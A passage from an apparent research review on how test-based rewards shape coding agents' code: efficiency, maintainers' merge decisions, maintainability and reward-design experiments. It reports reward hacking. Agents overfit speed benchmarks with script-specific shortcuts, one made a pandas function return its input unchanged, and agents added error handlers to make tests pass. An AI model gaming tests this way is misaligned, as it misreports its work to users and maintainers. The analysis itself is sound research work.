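Of these explanations, the pass/fail reward seems the most likely main cause, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Running the unfinished-file test proposed earlier on a base model, a copy trained on raters' preferences and a copy trained on tests alone would settle the question. If the base model already writes as many catch-all handlers as the two trained copies, the habit comes from pretraining. If only the copy trained on preferences writes more, the raters' preferences are the cause, and if only the copy trained on tests does, the reward is. Parris lists comparing a base model with one trained on human feedback as a priority for future work, but that comparison would leave out the copy trained on tests.

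Researchers outside the AI laboratories could use agents' logs, which record every command and its result, to study why agents add error handlers. If the handlers mostly appear right after a test run crashes, around the call that failed, agents are using them to get tests to pass. If they mostly appear in the first draft, around calls that never failed, the habit came from training, though researchers can't tell from the logs which stage produced it.

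## Writing code that runs efficiently

A pass/fail reward does not depend on the size of an edit, and it penalizes a hidden error only if a test triggers one. Running time does affect the reward, because test runs normally have a time limit and a program that exceeds it fails. Among programs that finish within the limit, differences in speed do not change the reward.

### What a time limit rewards

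Let T be the time a correct program needs for its slowest test, and L the limit. Then

reward = 1 if T ≤ L, and 0 if T > L.

Suppose the time limit is 3 seconds and the computer performs about 10 million simple operations a second, a plausible round figure for Python. A program can then perform about 30 million operations before it fails. If it needs n² operations for n items, it passes with up to about 5,500 items, the square root of 30 million. If it needs one operation per item, it passes with up to about 30 million items.

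| Items in the input | One operation per item | n² operations | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 s | 0.1 s | 1 and 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.0005 s | 2.5 s | 1 and 1 |
| 6,000 | 0.0006 s | 3.6 s | 1 and 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 s | about 17 minutes | 1 and 0 |

At 1,000 items the quadratic program takes a thousand times as long as the linear one, but both earn full reward. Training therefore discourages slowness only when it makes a program exceed the time limit. Milder waste is even less likely to do so. For example, a program that needs one operation per item but repeats all its work ten times passes with up to 3 million items.

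If 5 percent of training tasks include an input of more than 5,500 items, a model that always writes quadratic loops lowers its pass rate by up to 5 percentage points. In the earlier calculation, a gap of that size was enough to make the catch-all handler spread. But a model that can recognize those tasks needs to write fast code only for them. Recognizing them is easy in programming contests, where the problem usually states the maximum input size.

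Contest organisers include large inputs so that slow methods fail. Software projects have a reason to keep test inputs small, since developers run the tests many times a day. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-fficiency* that projects generally require unit tests to run quickly and keep performance tests separate. An agent trained on repository tests would therefore seldom lose reward for writing a quadratic loop.

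Even contest problems may do little to encourage fast code when used as training data. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, used contest problems published by DeepMind. On the problems they selected for training, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99 percent took less than half a second. The researchers added tests with much larger inputs and trained copies of the model Qwen 2.5 7B under different time limits.

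Tightening the time limit from 2 seconds to 0.5 seconds raised the share of the model's solutions that were correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions from 22.1 to 29.4 percent. The share of correct solutions barely changed (46.6 and 47.3 percent), so the tighter limit made the code faster without making it less reliable. A limit can also be too tight. When each test had its own limit, derived from human running times, the share of correct solutions fell by roughly 17 to 27 percent.

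### Comparisons with human solutions

Writing efficient code without being asked is an unwritten norm, and a model's ability to speed up code on request doesn't show whether it follows that norm. Contest tasks fall somewhere in between, because contestants know about the time limit even if the problem text doesn't stress speed.

Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiBench-X*, collected 623 contest problems, mostly recent ones that models were unlikely to have seen in training, and tested 26 models in six programming languages. The human baseline is demanding. For running time it is the fastest accepted solution the researchers found, and for memory the one that needed least. A model's time score on a problem is

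human running time / model's running time,

capped at 1, and it is 0 if the solution fails any test. The best average was 62 percent, for Qwen3-32B. That figure is easy to misread as a measure of speed alone, but the model solved only 70 percent of the problems and scored 0 on the rest. Dividing by the pass rate gives the average on solved problems, which the last two columns show for time and peak memory.

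| Model | Pass rate | Time score | Time score, solved problems | Memory score, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 62% | 88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 61% | 84% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 48% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 48% | 60% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 25% | 56% | 98% |

On the problems they solved, all five models used nearly as little peak memory as the most memory-efficient human solution, perhaps partly because the language runtime takes up much of a small program's memory. Speed varied far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems, but its code was among the slowest, though it may have solved harder problems, where a fast method is less obvious.

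These models are from 2025 or earlier, but the weak link between a model's ability and the speed of its code seems to persist. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. One possible explanation is that training rewards speed only up to a limit that most correct programs already meet.

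Models do better in more recent comparisons with experts. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 306 tasks from PerfCodeBench, a benchmark of performance-critical code such as hashing, sorting and reading log files. Each task has a plain working program as a baseline and a faster one by a human expert. GPT-5.4 solved 78 percent of the tasks. Of its correct programs, 65 percent were at least as fast as the expert's, while 19 percent were no faster than the baseline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved fewer tasks (64 percent), but 76 percent of its correct programs were at least as fast as the expert's. Because tasks like these give a model good reason to prioritize speed, the results are weak evidence of how efficient its code is when nothing signals that speed matters.

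### Obvious waste and the fastest program

A model whose code is slower than the fastest contestant's has arguably broken no norm, since most human code is not optimized either. Programmers often advise each other not to optimize code until they have measured it and found it too slow, and optimized code can be harder to read.

The objection is correct about the norm, since reviewers expect code to avoid obvious waste, such as a quadratic loop where a single pass would do, but rarely expect the fastest possible program. Qing and colleagues describe their baseline as an optimized gold standard, as opposed to average human performance. Comparing code with that baseline shows how much faster it could be, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the code meets reviewers' expectations.

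Chambon and colleagues rank each solution among many correct human ones, which allows a fairer comparison. After Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on correctness alone with the original tests, 43.5 percent of its solutions were correct, and 18.0 percent were both correct and in the faster half of the human ranking. So 41 percent of its correct solutions were in the faster half, compared with the 50 percent expected of a typical successful contestant. For CWM 32B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 44 percent. Only 4 to 5 percent of each model's correct solutions ranked in the fastest tenth.

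By this measure, the models wrote slightly slower code than an ordinary contestant and rarely wrote the fastest code. Contestants work under a time limit, so they probably take more care over speed than most programmers do in everyday work.

The average could still hide some badly wasteful programs. Qing and colleagues classified the causes of inefficiency in code written by three models. Depending on the model, redundant computation, the most obvious kind of waste, accounted for 23 to 30 percent of cases, and a poor choice of algorithm for 28 to 37 percent. These are shares of the inefficiencies, so we can't tell from them how many programs an ordinary reviewer would send back.

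None of this covers a coding agent that fixes a bug in a repository without trying to make the code fast. A researcher could test that case by taking patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, running them on much larger inputs, and timing them against the maintainers' fixes. A patch that is far slower than the maintainers' fix would break the norm, even if an expert could have made both faster.

### Speeding up code on request

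The main repository benchmarks for efficiency all measure speed. In *SWE-fficiency*, an agent receives a widely used Python library, such as numpy or pandas, and a script that runs slowly. It has to change the library so that the script runs faster and the existing tests still pass. The 498 tasks come from pull requests in which developers did this, and their changes are the human baseline. The score for a task is the agent's speedup divided by the developer's. If the developer's change makes the script 5 times as fast and the agent's makes it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 0.24.

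Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.225, followed by GPT-5 with 0.157 and GPT-5.2 with 0.148. GPT-5.2 scored this low even though its patches were correct and faster than the expert's on 52 percent of tasks, because the benchmark uses the harmonic mean, which weights low scores heavily. An agent that scores 2 on one task and 0.1 on another has an ordinary average of 1.05 but a harmonic mean of 0.19. The agents often beat the expert, but on other tasks they missed most of a large possible gain.

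Ma, Hashemi and colleagues found that agents tended to stop after the first measurable improvement. More than 68 percent of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Agents also favoured shortcuts, such as storing earlier results or adding a fast path for the shape of data in the script used to measure speed, while experts reduced the work for every input. In the worst cases, the script ran faster because the library no longer worked properly. One agent, for example, made a pandas function return its input unchanged. When someone asks for speed and measures it with one script, an agent can overfit to that script much as it can overfit to tests.

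Two similar benchmarks differ mainly in how they check the result. *SWE-Perf* (2025) has 140 tasks, specifies which functions to optimize, and uses the project's own tests to measure both correctness and speed. GSO (2025) has 102 tasks and times the result with performance tests that the agent can't see. Kadam cites GSO's original result, that leading agents succeeded on fewer than 5 percent of tasks. That figure and the *SWE-fficiency* scores are for models that their developers have since replaced.

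Results on these benchmarks do not show whether agents keep the efficiency norm. Few human programmers could speed up numpy, so an agent that fails to do so is not necessarily breaking the norm, and a model that can write fast code may still not do so unless asked.

### Rewards that include running time

Jing and colleagues compared a correctness-only reward with rewards that include running time, using the same model, Qwen3-32B, and the same training tasks. Their full reward first computes how much of the gap between the plain program and the expert's program a correct solution closes:

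g = (T_plain − T_model) / (T_plain − T_expert), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The reward for a correct solution is g, plus 0.16 if it is faster than the plain program and another 0.10 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. If the plain program takes 10 seconds, the expert's 2 and the model's 4, the model's solution saves 6 of the 8 seconds that the expert's saves, so g is 0.75 and the reward is 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. Correct solutions get at least 0.15 and failed ones at most 0.10, so a failed solution never scores higher than a correct one, however fast it runs.

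The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks, out of 306. Percentages in brackets are shares of the solved tasks.

| Reward in training | Solved | No faster than the plain program | At least as fast as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34 | 9 (26%) | 17 (50%) |
| Correctness only | 153 | 56 (37%) | 50 (33%) |
| Running time only | 116 | 19 (16%) | 54 (47%) |
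| Full reward | 167 | 25 (15%) | 79 (47%) |

The clearest comparison is between the second and fourth rows. The model solved about half the tasks after training with either reward, but it wrote more than twice as many slow solutions when the reward was for correctness only.

The first two rows give a rare before-and-after comparison, which is needed to support the erosion claim. Under correctness-only training, the share of slow solutions rose from 26 to 37 percent, and the share that matched the expert fell. But this is weak evidence of erosion. The starting model solved only 34 tasks, so a handful of programs could account for the change, and those 34 were presumably the easiest. The trained model also wrote far more programs that beat the plain version, 97 against 25.

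The preference for speed carried over only modestly to new tasks. On *EffiBench-X* problems that both the starting model and the model trained with the full reward solved, the trained model's programs were 3.9 percent faster on average, and they were faster on 58 percent of the problems. The study does not establish that this difference is statistically significant.

Adding running time to the reward is difficult. When Chambon and colleagues gave faster correct programs a higher reward on the original contest tests, the share of solutions that were correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions rose from 18.0 to 18.9 percent at best. The tests were too short to separate fast programs from slow ones, and the timings were noisy. When the researchers reran unchanged code on the machines that were also doing the training, its rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points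 on average, so they had to move the timing to isolated machines.

Another pass/fail reward with a stricter condition worked best. A solution earned the reward only if it was correct and ranked in the fastest 30 percent of human solutions on the large-input tests. Compared with correctness-only training on the same enlarged set of tests, the share of solutions in the faster half rose from 20.6 to 31.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 35.6 to 50.4 percent for CWM 32B. The share of correct solutions fell by about one percentage point or less. A reward for speed alone produced no correct solutions.

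Rewarding speed can also make very slow solutions more common. Chambon and colleagues point to an earlier system, Afterburner, whose reward sums separate scores for format, correctness and efficiency. Training improved efficiency overall, but the share of solutions slower than every human reference rose from 0.33 to 7.33 percent. Those solutions are the most likely to contain obvious waste, so average efficiency can improve while more solutions violate the norm.

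Speed and correctness also seem to compete when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) varied how strict the test coverage was during reinforcement learning. Models trained with stricter coverage exceeded time or memory limits less often but gave more wrong answers, so the share of problems solved stayed about the same. The trade-off appeared on medium problems for a 7-billion-parameter model and only on hard ones for a 32-billion-parameter model. This agrees with the earlier prediction that habits competing with the score for limited resources suffer most on hard tasks.

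## How passing patches fare with maintainers and in later work

Edit size, error handling and running time are separate measurements. A maintainer considers them together, along with many other qualities that nobody has measured, before merging the patch or asking for changes. Later contributors have to build on the resulting code.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests), reviewed 296 agent patches. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus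 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

The maintainers reviewed the patches much as they normally would, but without the automated checks that usually run on a pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also made two allowances that favour the agents. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, and it deleted leftover debugging files before the review.

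The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, although the projects had once merged all of them. So a rejection may reflect the reviewer's taste as much as the patch. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = share of issues on which maintainers accept the model's patch / 0.68.

A model with a raw rate of 34 percent therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent. A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. This lowers the models' rates only a little, since the maintainers found a valid patch among the failing ones for only one of 27 issues.

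On average, maintainers' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores, or 24 points below after adjusting for reviewers' disagreement. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues, while maintainers accepted its patch on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, a little over 40 percent of the passing patches fell short of acceptance, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

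The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, and the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches from their projects' history and accepted them more readily, which would make the gap look too large. But METR found a similar result with a more lenient criterion, which counted a patch as a success if maintainers estimated that it was at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the human patches met this criterion, and the models' scores were again roughly half their scores from the tests alone.

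METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR also expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The experiment in which ten extra words cut over-editing by a third makes that plausible.

### Norm breaches and functional faults

For each rejection the maintainers gave a main reason. Only some of these reasons concern norms.

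| Reason | What it covers | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not resolve the issue, or it has bugs | Functional fault |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and damages it | Functional fault, sometimes the result of changing too much |
| Code quality | Verbose code, departures from the project's standards | Mostly tacit norms, partly written rules |
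| Other | No documented reason | Unknown |

The first two rows cover faults that better tests would have caught, such as a patch that does not fix the bug, so norm breaches explain only part of the 24 points. The code-quality row also includes breaches of rules that a project has written down, like the missing changelog entry in Jinja. Because each rejection has one main reason, the breakdown doesn't show how many of the functionally faulty patches also broke norms.

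In METR's breakdown, maintainers' complaints about quality did not increase with each new model. The simplest form of the erosion claim predicts that they would, since laboratories have been doing more reinforcement learning. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more core faults among the passing ones. From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, acceptance barely changed, while many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

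Maintainers judge quality only in patches that pass the tests, so a model that fixes more bugs gives them more patches whose quality they can fault. The middle step could therefore be mistaken for erosion.

GPT-5, released around the same time as Sonnet 4.5, was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The over-editing measurements showed a similar difference between the two companies' models. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain that difference.

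METR also examined whether the gap is widening, but the evidence for a trend is very weak. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it has the opposite sign. The newest model in the study is also now a year old.

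### When reviewers know the author

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a revision that had passed the automated checks. They were less willing if they knew an AI had written it, even for routine work, and the largest drop was for restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged. Experienced reviewers were as reluctant as others.

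The reasons maintainers give in public are hard to use as evidence about norms. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) sorted the reasons open-source maintainers marked contributions as AI slop. Some patches did not fix the problem, which is a functional fault. Others were unreasonably large or small, or ignored the contribution guidelines. But some maintainers refuse AI contributions on principle, others wrote only that the code looked AI-generated, and in most cases maintainers left no comment.

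Acceptance in practice can also be higher than in METR's study. Projects merged 73.5 percent of the agent-written pull requests examined in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026). Many of the merged pull requests added warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style, though they often removed old warnings too. The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because somebody had chosen to submit these pull requests and could revise them, whereas METR's maintainers saw every passing patch as the agent had left it. METR also paid its reviewers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they had reason to look closely.

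### Structure that tests do not check

A list of explicit criteria can partly replace a maintainer's review. *SWE Atlas* uses such lists for 70 restructuring tasks, whose reference solutions change between 35 and 2,073 lines. Each submission must pass the tests, and a language model then checks it against about 17 yes-or-no criteria that experienced engineers wrote for the task. The model's verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders.

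Claude Opus 4.7 did best, succeeding on 48.6 percent of tasks in Claude Code, followed by GPT-5.4 in Codex with 44.3 percent. In a plainer agent program that gave every model the same tools, both scored between 38 and 39 percent, whereas tests alone would have given scores of 60 to 80 percent. The criteria that separated strong models from weak ones were whether the restructuring achieved its aim, such as removing duplicated logic, and whether the agent deleted the code it had replaced.

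Some tasks explicitly ask for obsolete code to be deleted, so leaving it in place does not always break an unwritten norm. One request for k6, a load-testing tool, was to replace an old pair of methods with a new one, and it listed the method and fields to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left all the old code in place. The new method also failed a hidden test because it ran the same source code again instead of returning the saved result. An unknown share of the low scores in *SWE Atlas* comes from unfinished or faulty work like this. *SWE Atlas* also has no score for human programmers who attempted the tasks without having seen the criteria. On a sample of 30 tasks, scores rose with every release from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7, which again does not fit the simple erosion story.

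*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates structure from function more cleanly. Its 21 tasks are set in small C++ projects that the researchers wrote so that either a shortcut or a sound design could satisfy the request. Hidden tests check behaviour, and hidden structural checks look for the shortcut. The researchers ran 23 configurations, each a model used directly or through its developer's agent software.

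In one task, a small addition function has to support four number types, which the agent learns about over three steps. These are the two main designs, shortened:

```cpp
// A separate function for each type
int    add(int a, int b)       { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
// ... and two more for the other types

// One shared core
template <typename T> T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
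```

According to the paper's text, 17 of the 23 configurations wrote a separate function for each type. Their code gave the right sums, but every further type would need another copy of the function. For a one-line function this matters little, and plenty of C++ programmers would accept it in review. The consequences are more serious in other tasks. In one, many configurations passed the tests with a function that was only supposed to hand data to the next module but also did some of that module's validation. Anyone who later changes the validation rules could easily miss the checks in that function.

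The configurations passed both the functional tests and the structural checks in 36.2 percent of the 483 attempts. In another 13.3 percent, the code passed every test and failed only on structure. In most of the other failures, the code failed functional tests or did not compile. The agents could read the project but not run anything, which surely reduced their functional passes. The count of purely structural failures is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 64 but its task-by-task list adds up to 32 and has 13 for the addition task, not 17.

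The structural checks are also rough. Several search the code for particular words, and one looks for names that follow the project's pattern, such as "SortView", so a sound design with an unexpected name could fail. The researchers tested the checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses. But five of the tasks were not solved by any configuration, and without human attempts it's hard to know whether those five measure common practice or the researchers' own preferences.

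The pass rate in *Needle in the Repo* drops most steeply between tasks with a single change (53.5 percent of attempts) and tasks with several changes in a row (20.6 percent). A design choice from the first step stays in the code and affects every later step.

### Continuing from human or agent code

Maintainability is the usual name for how easily people can change code later, and many tacit norms exist for its sake. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They had agents continue from two versions of the same project. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps of work:

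1. Empty the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, leaving their names and parameters.
2. Have a language model describe what the missing code did, and have an agent write it again from that description.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests that the human original passed and still fails the tests for the original issue.
4. Give the agent the original issue twice, once on the human code and once on its own version, and grade both patches with the benchmark's tests.

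The researchers did this with four models and four benchmarks. The table shows how the percentage of issues resolved changed when the agent started from agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
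| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The last row rests on 16 tasks, so one task changes the result by about 6 points. In the second row, 3.1 points is one task out of 32. The larger benchmarks are more informative, and agent code did worse in seven of their eight comparisons. In the published counts summed over all runs, agents resolved 1,362 issues from human code and 1,231 from agent code, a difference of about 5 percentage points. The average loss across models was smallest for bug fixes (4 points) and largest for restructuring (8 points).

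The two starting points gave different results in 454 cases. The human start gave the better result in 64.3 percent of them, whereas chance alone would have split them about evenly. The agent start did better in the other 35.7 percent, partly by chance, because each agent ran only once from each starting point.

To find out what separates the two groups, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of these cases:

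log( odds that the human start wins ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the code or the task, and a one-unit increase in x multiplies the odds by exp(b). One feature is 1 if the agent's first version changed how the function checks its input or handles errors, and 0 otherwise. Its exp(b) is 1.83 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the human start would win 60 percent of split cases without such a change, it would win 73 percent with one. Standard measures of the first version's complexity and length made no detectable difference. The human start also won more often on easier tasks, and when the follow-up edit was longer on the agent's code than on the human code.

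The statistical model fits the data weakly overall, and a predictor need not be a cause. The researchers therefore had a language model examine 262 cases in which starting from the human version gave a better result than starting from the agent's, and the two versions differed in more than style. The difference was still fully present after the second step in 86 percent of these cases, but the language model could trace the failing test to it in only 54 (21 percent), which leaves most of the failures unexplained.

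The traced cases do not all show excessive caution. In a C program, the human-written function stopped and reported failure when a call failed. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the error and continued, which breaks the norm against hiding errors. But in a Python project, the agent left out a check, so its function accepted a call with two lists that the human-written code rejected.

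### Whether the comparison favours human code

The second example points to a weakness in the design. Someone wrote the original issue after using the human code, and the benchmark's tests record how that code behaves. If a test expects an error for two lists, an agent whose version accepts two lists will fail, even if accepting them is reasonable and the description did not rule it out. Any code that differs from the human version may fail, whether or not it is harder to maintain.

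By a rough estimate, such mismatches can explain only part of the human start's advantage. If all 54 traced failures were mismatches of this kind with no bearing on maintainability, excluding them would still leave the human start ahead by 238 cases to 162, or about 60 percent of cases. There would, however, be much less reason to think that error handling is what makes agent code harder to build on.

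The selection of tasks may also favour human code. Each issue describes a defect or gap in the human version. Step 3 excluded any agent rewrite that did not share it, so the experiment left out some cases in which the agent's code was better on the point the issue raised. Patel and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias, though they write that a large majority of tasks passed the filter. For SWE-bench Verified, between 186 and 233 of the 441 usable tasks remained, depending on the model. Many of the others presumably dropped out because the rewrite broke existing tests.

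A fairer experiment, which nobody appears to have tried, would also have people use the agent's version, report the problems they find, and write tests for the fixes. Agents would then resolve those issues starting from the human's version and from the agent's. If they still did better with the human's version, maintainability would be a much better explanation for the difference.

### Three changes in a row

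Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different diagnosis in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent did the second and third tasks once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Human reviewers confirmed that every hidden test checks something the instruction asks for, which reduces the risk that an agent fails for missing an unstated detail.

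Agents' solve rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, which is about the same loss as in CodeThread. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs of runs by whether the agent's earlier work passed the tests of the earlier tasks. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

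| Agent's earlier work | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |

About nine tenths of the 5.6 points come from the middle row. In one such case, an agent had to make a library for reading patches accept text as well as files. Its code dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, a functional fault that caused failures in hidden tests the agent never saw. In the next task, the agent found its faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

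Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that passes all earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. On the stricter measure in the last column, they can rule out all but a very small disadvantage. On the new task alone, a disadvantage of up to 4 points remains possible, which is close to the loss in CodeThread. The 647 pairs also cover only cases where the agent had done well so far, so its code may have resembled the developers' more than usual. They are a poor sample for measuring how much passing but badly structured code harms later work.

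Differences in design could explain the rest of the disagreement. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites the functions that the next issue concerns, so work on that issue has to deal with any oddities in the agent's version. In the sequences, 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones, and the typical project has under 2,000 lines.

One of the sequences nevertheless shows passing code that failed later. The parse_crontab project had to run on Python 3, which lacks some names that exist in Python 2. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the task exercised them. Both versions passed the tests for two tasks. Later code from the project's history used the old names elsewhere in the file, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version. A programmer who expects the file to grow would prefer the developer's solution,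 but no test at the time required it. This case also has the bias discussed above, because the people who wrote the later code knew that the names were available.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether properties of the agent's earlier change, such as how many more lines it altered than the developers' change, predicted trouble with the next task. None did, but there were only 36 cases of trouble, so the intervals are wide. The experiment also had no reviewers, so it did not measure how much large changes burden them.

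### Longer sequences and human successors

Real projects go through many more than three changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents by having them repeatedly extend their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The specifications force the agents to make design decisions but don't prescribe the internal structure. No agent completed any problem, and the best one passed 14.8 percent of the checkpoints.

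The code also got worse on structural measures as the agents extended it. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, it was 2.3 times as verbose and, on a measure of structural decay, 2.0 times as eroded. The open-source projects deteriorated less often over their histories, and by smaller margins. This is the most direct sign that agents neglect structure when they work alone for a long time. But the comparison isn't matched, because the agents extended their own programs to meet a series of demands without review, while established open-source projects have maintainers who reject bad changes. Structural measures also don't establish how hard the code is to continue, since complexity and length did not predict which starting point won in CodeThread.

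In all of these experiments, the successors are agents. The main evidence on people comes from *Echoes of AI* (2025), a preregistered experiment in which developers worked by hand to extend code that others had written with or without AI assistants. It found no sign that AI assistance had made the code harder to maintain. However, with the assistants of that time, a human author was in charge of every change and could apply norms that the assistant had missed. Patel and colleagues did not test people continuing an agent's unsupervised work because they would have had to recruit too many developers.

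## Training experiments that vary the reward

To test how the reward affects the way a model writes code, researchers can train copies of the model on the same tasks with different rewards and compare the code they write. Comparing finished agents can't show the reward's effect, because they also differ in their data, size and much else. Zhu and colleagues ran a training experiment of this kind after measuring over-editing in frontier models.

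The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to repair 4,141 programs that they had damaged in one to ten places each. They then tested it on 400 programs with 20 kinds of damage it had not seen in training, such as "break" in place of "continue" or "min" in place of "max".

### A reward that charges for unnecessary edits

Under the reward with an edit penalty, a repair that fails the tests scores −0.2, and a repair that passes scores

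reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance.

A passing repair with an excess of 0.3 therefore scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess scores lower. For the log function in the constructed example, the rewards would be as follows.

| Patch | Excess edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One-token fix | 0 | 0.10 |
| Catch-all patch | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Any patch that fails the tests | any | −0.20 |
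| Quadratic patch | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| Full rewrite | 0.75 | −0.65 |

This ranking could lead training to favour failed repairs over quadratic patches. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, compares 16 repairs of each program, and in a group of eight failed repairs and eight quadratic patches, the failures would score above the average of −0.26. But every task had a small repair, and the model evidently found it often enough to avoid this problem. The model also couldn't benefit from leaving a program unchanged, as it could under the reward in *CROCODIL*, because an unchanged program fails the tests.

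The model repaired 73.5 percent of the 400 test programs after training on correctness alone, with an average excess of 0.189. After training with the edit penalty, it repaired 78.2 percent, with an average excess of 0.050. The difference of 19 repairs could be chance, but there is no sign that smaller edits reduced correctness.

The tendency toward small edits carried over to real bugs in another language. On Java bugs from the Defects4J benchmark, the average excess fell from 0.114 before training to 0.060 after, while the pass rate barely changed (7.4 to 7.0 percent). With pass rates this low, the averages come from few repairs, presumably of the easiest bugs.

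### Eroded or merely unimproved

The excess of 0.189 after correctness-only training would support the erosion claim if the untrained model had made much smaller edits, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the untrained model's excess on the same test. They do report an excess of 0.089 for it on a variant in which every program has exactly one bug. Because the tests differ, these numbers do not show that correctness-only training doubled the excess. With the edit penalty, the excess was 0.024 in the one-bug experiment and 0.050 in the main one.

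Runs that limited how much training could change the model give a better clue to the untrained model's excess. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on its rank. With the edit penalty and the smallest add-on (rank 1), the model's excess on the main test was 0.166. It fell steadily with larger add-ons, to 0.051 at rank 64. A penalty on large edits is unlikely to have made edits larger, so the untrained model's excess was probably at least 0.166. If so, correctness-only training added at most about 0.02, and it may have added nothing.

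This experiment suggests that rewarding only correctness did not improve adherence to the norm and did little to weaken it, as the theory predicts for a habit that hardly affects whether tests pass. The runs were short, apparently around 100 steps, so a slower decline could have gone unnoticed.

The LoRA runs also show that a small change to a model is enough to make its edits smaller. The pass rate stopped rising at rank 16, while the excess kept falling up to rank 64. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference, not a new coding skill. This agrees with their prompting experiment, in which one added clause shrank edits.

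### Learning from examples of small repairs

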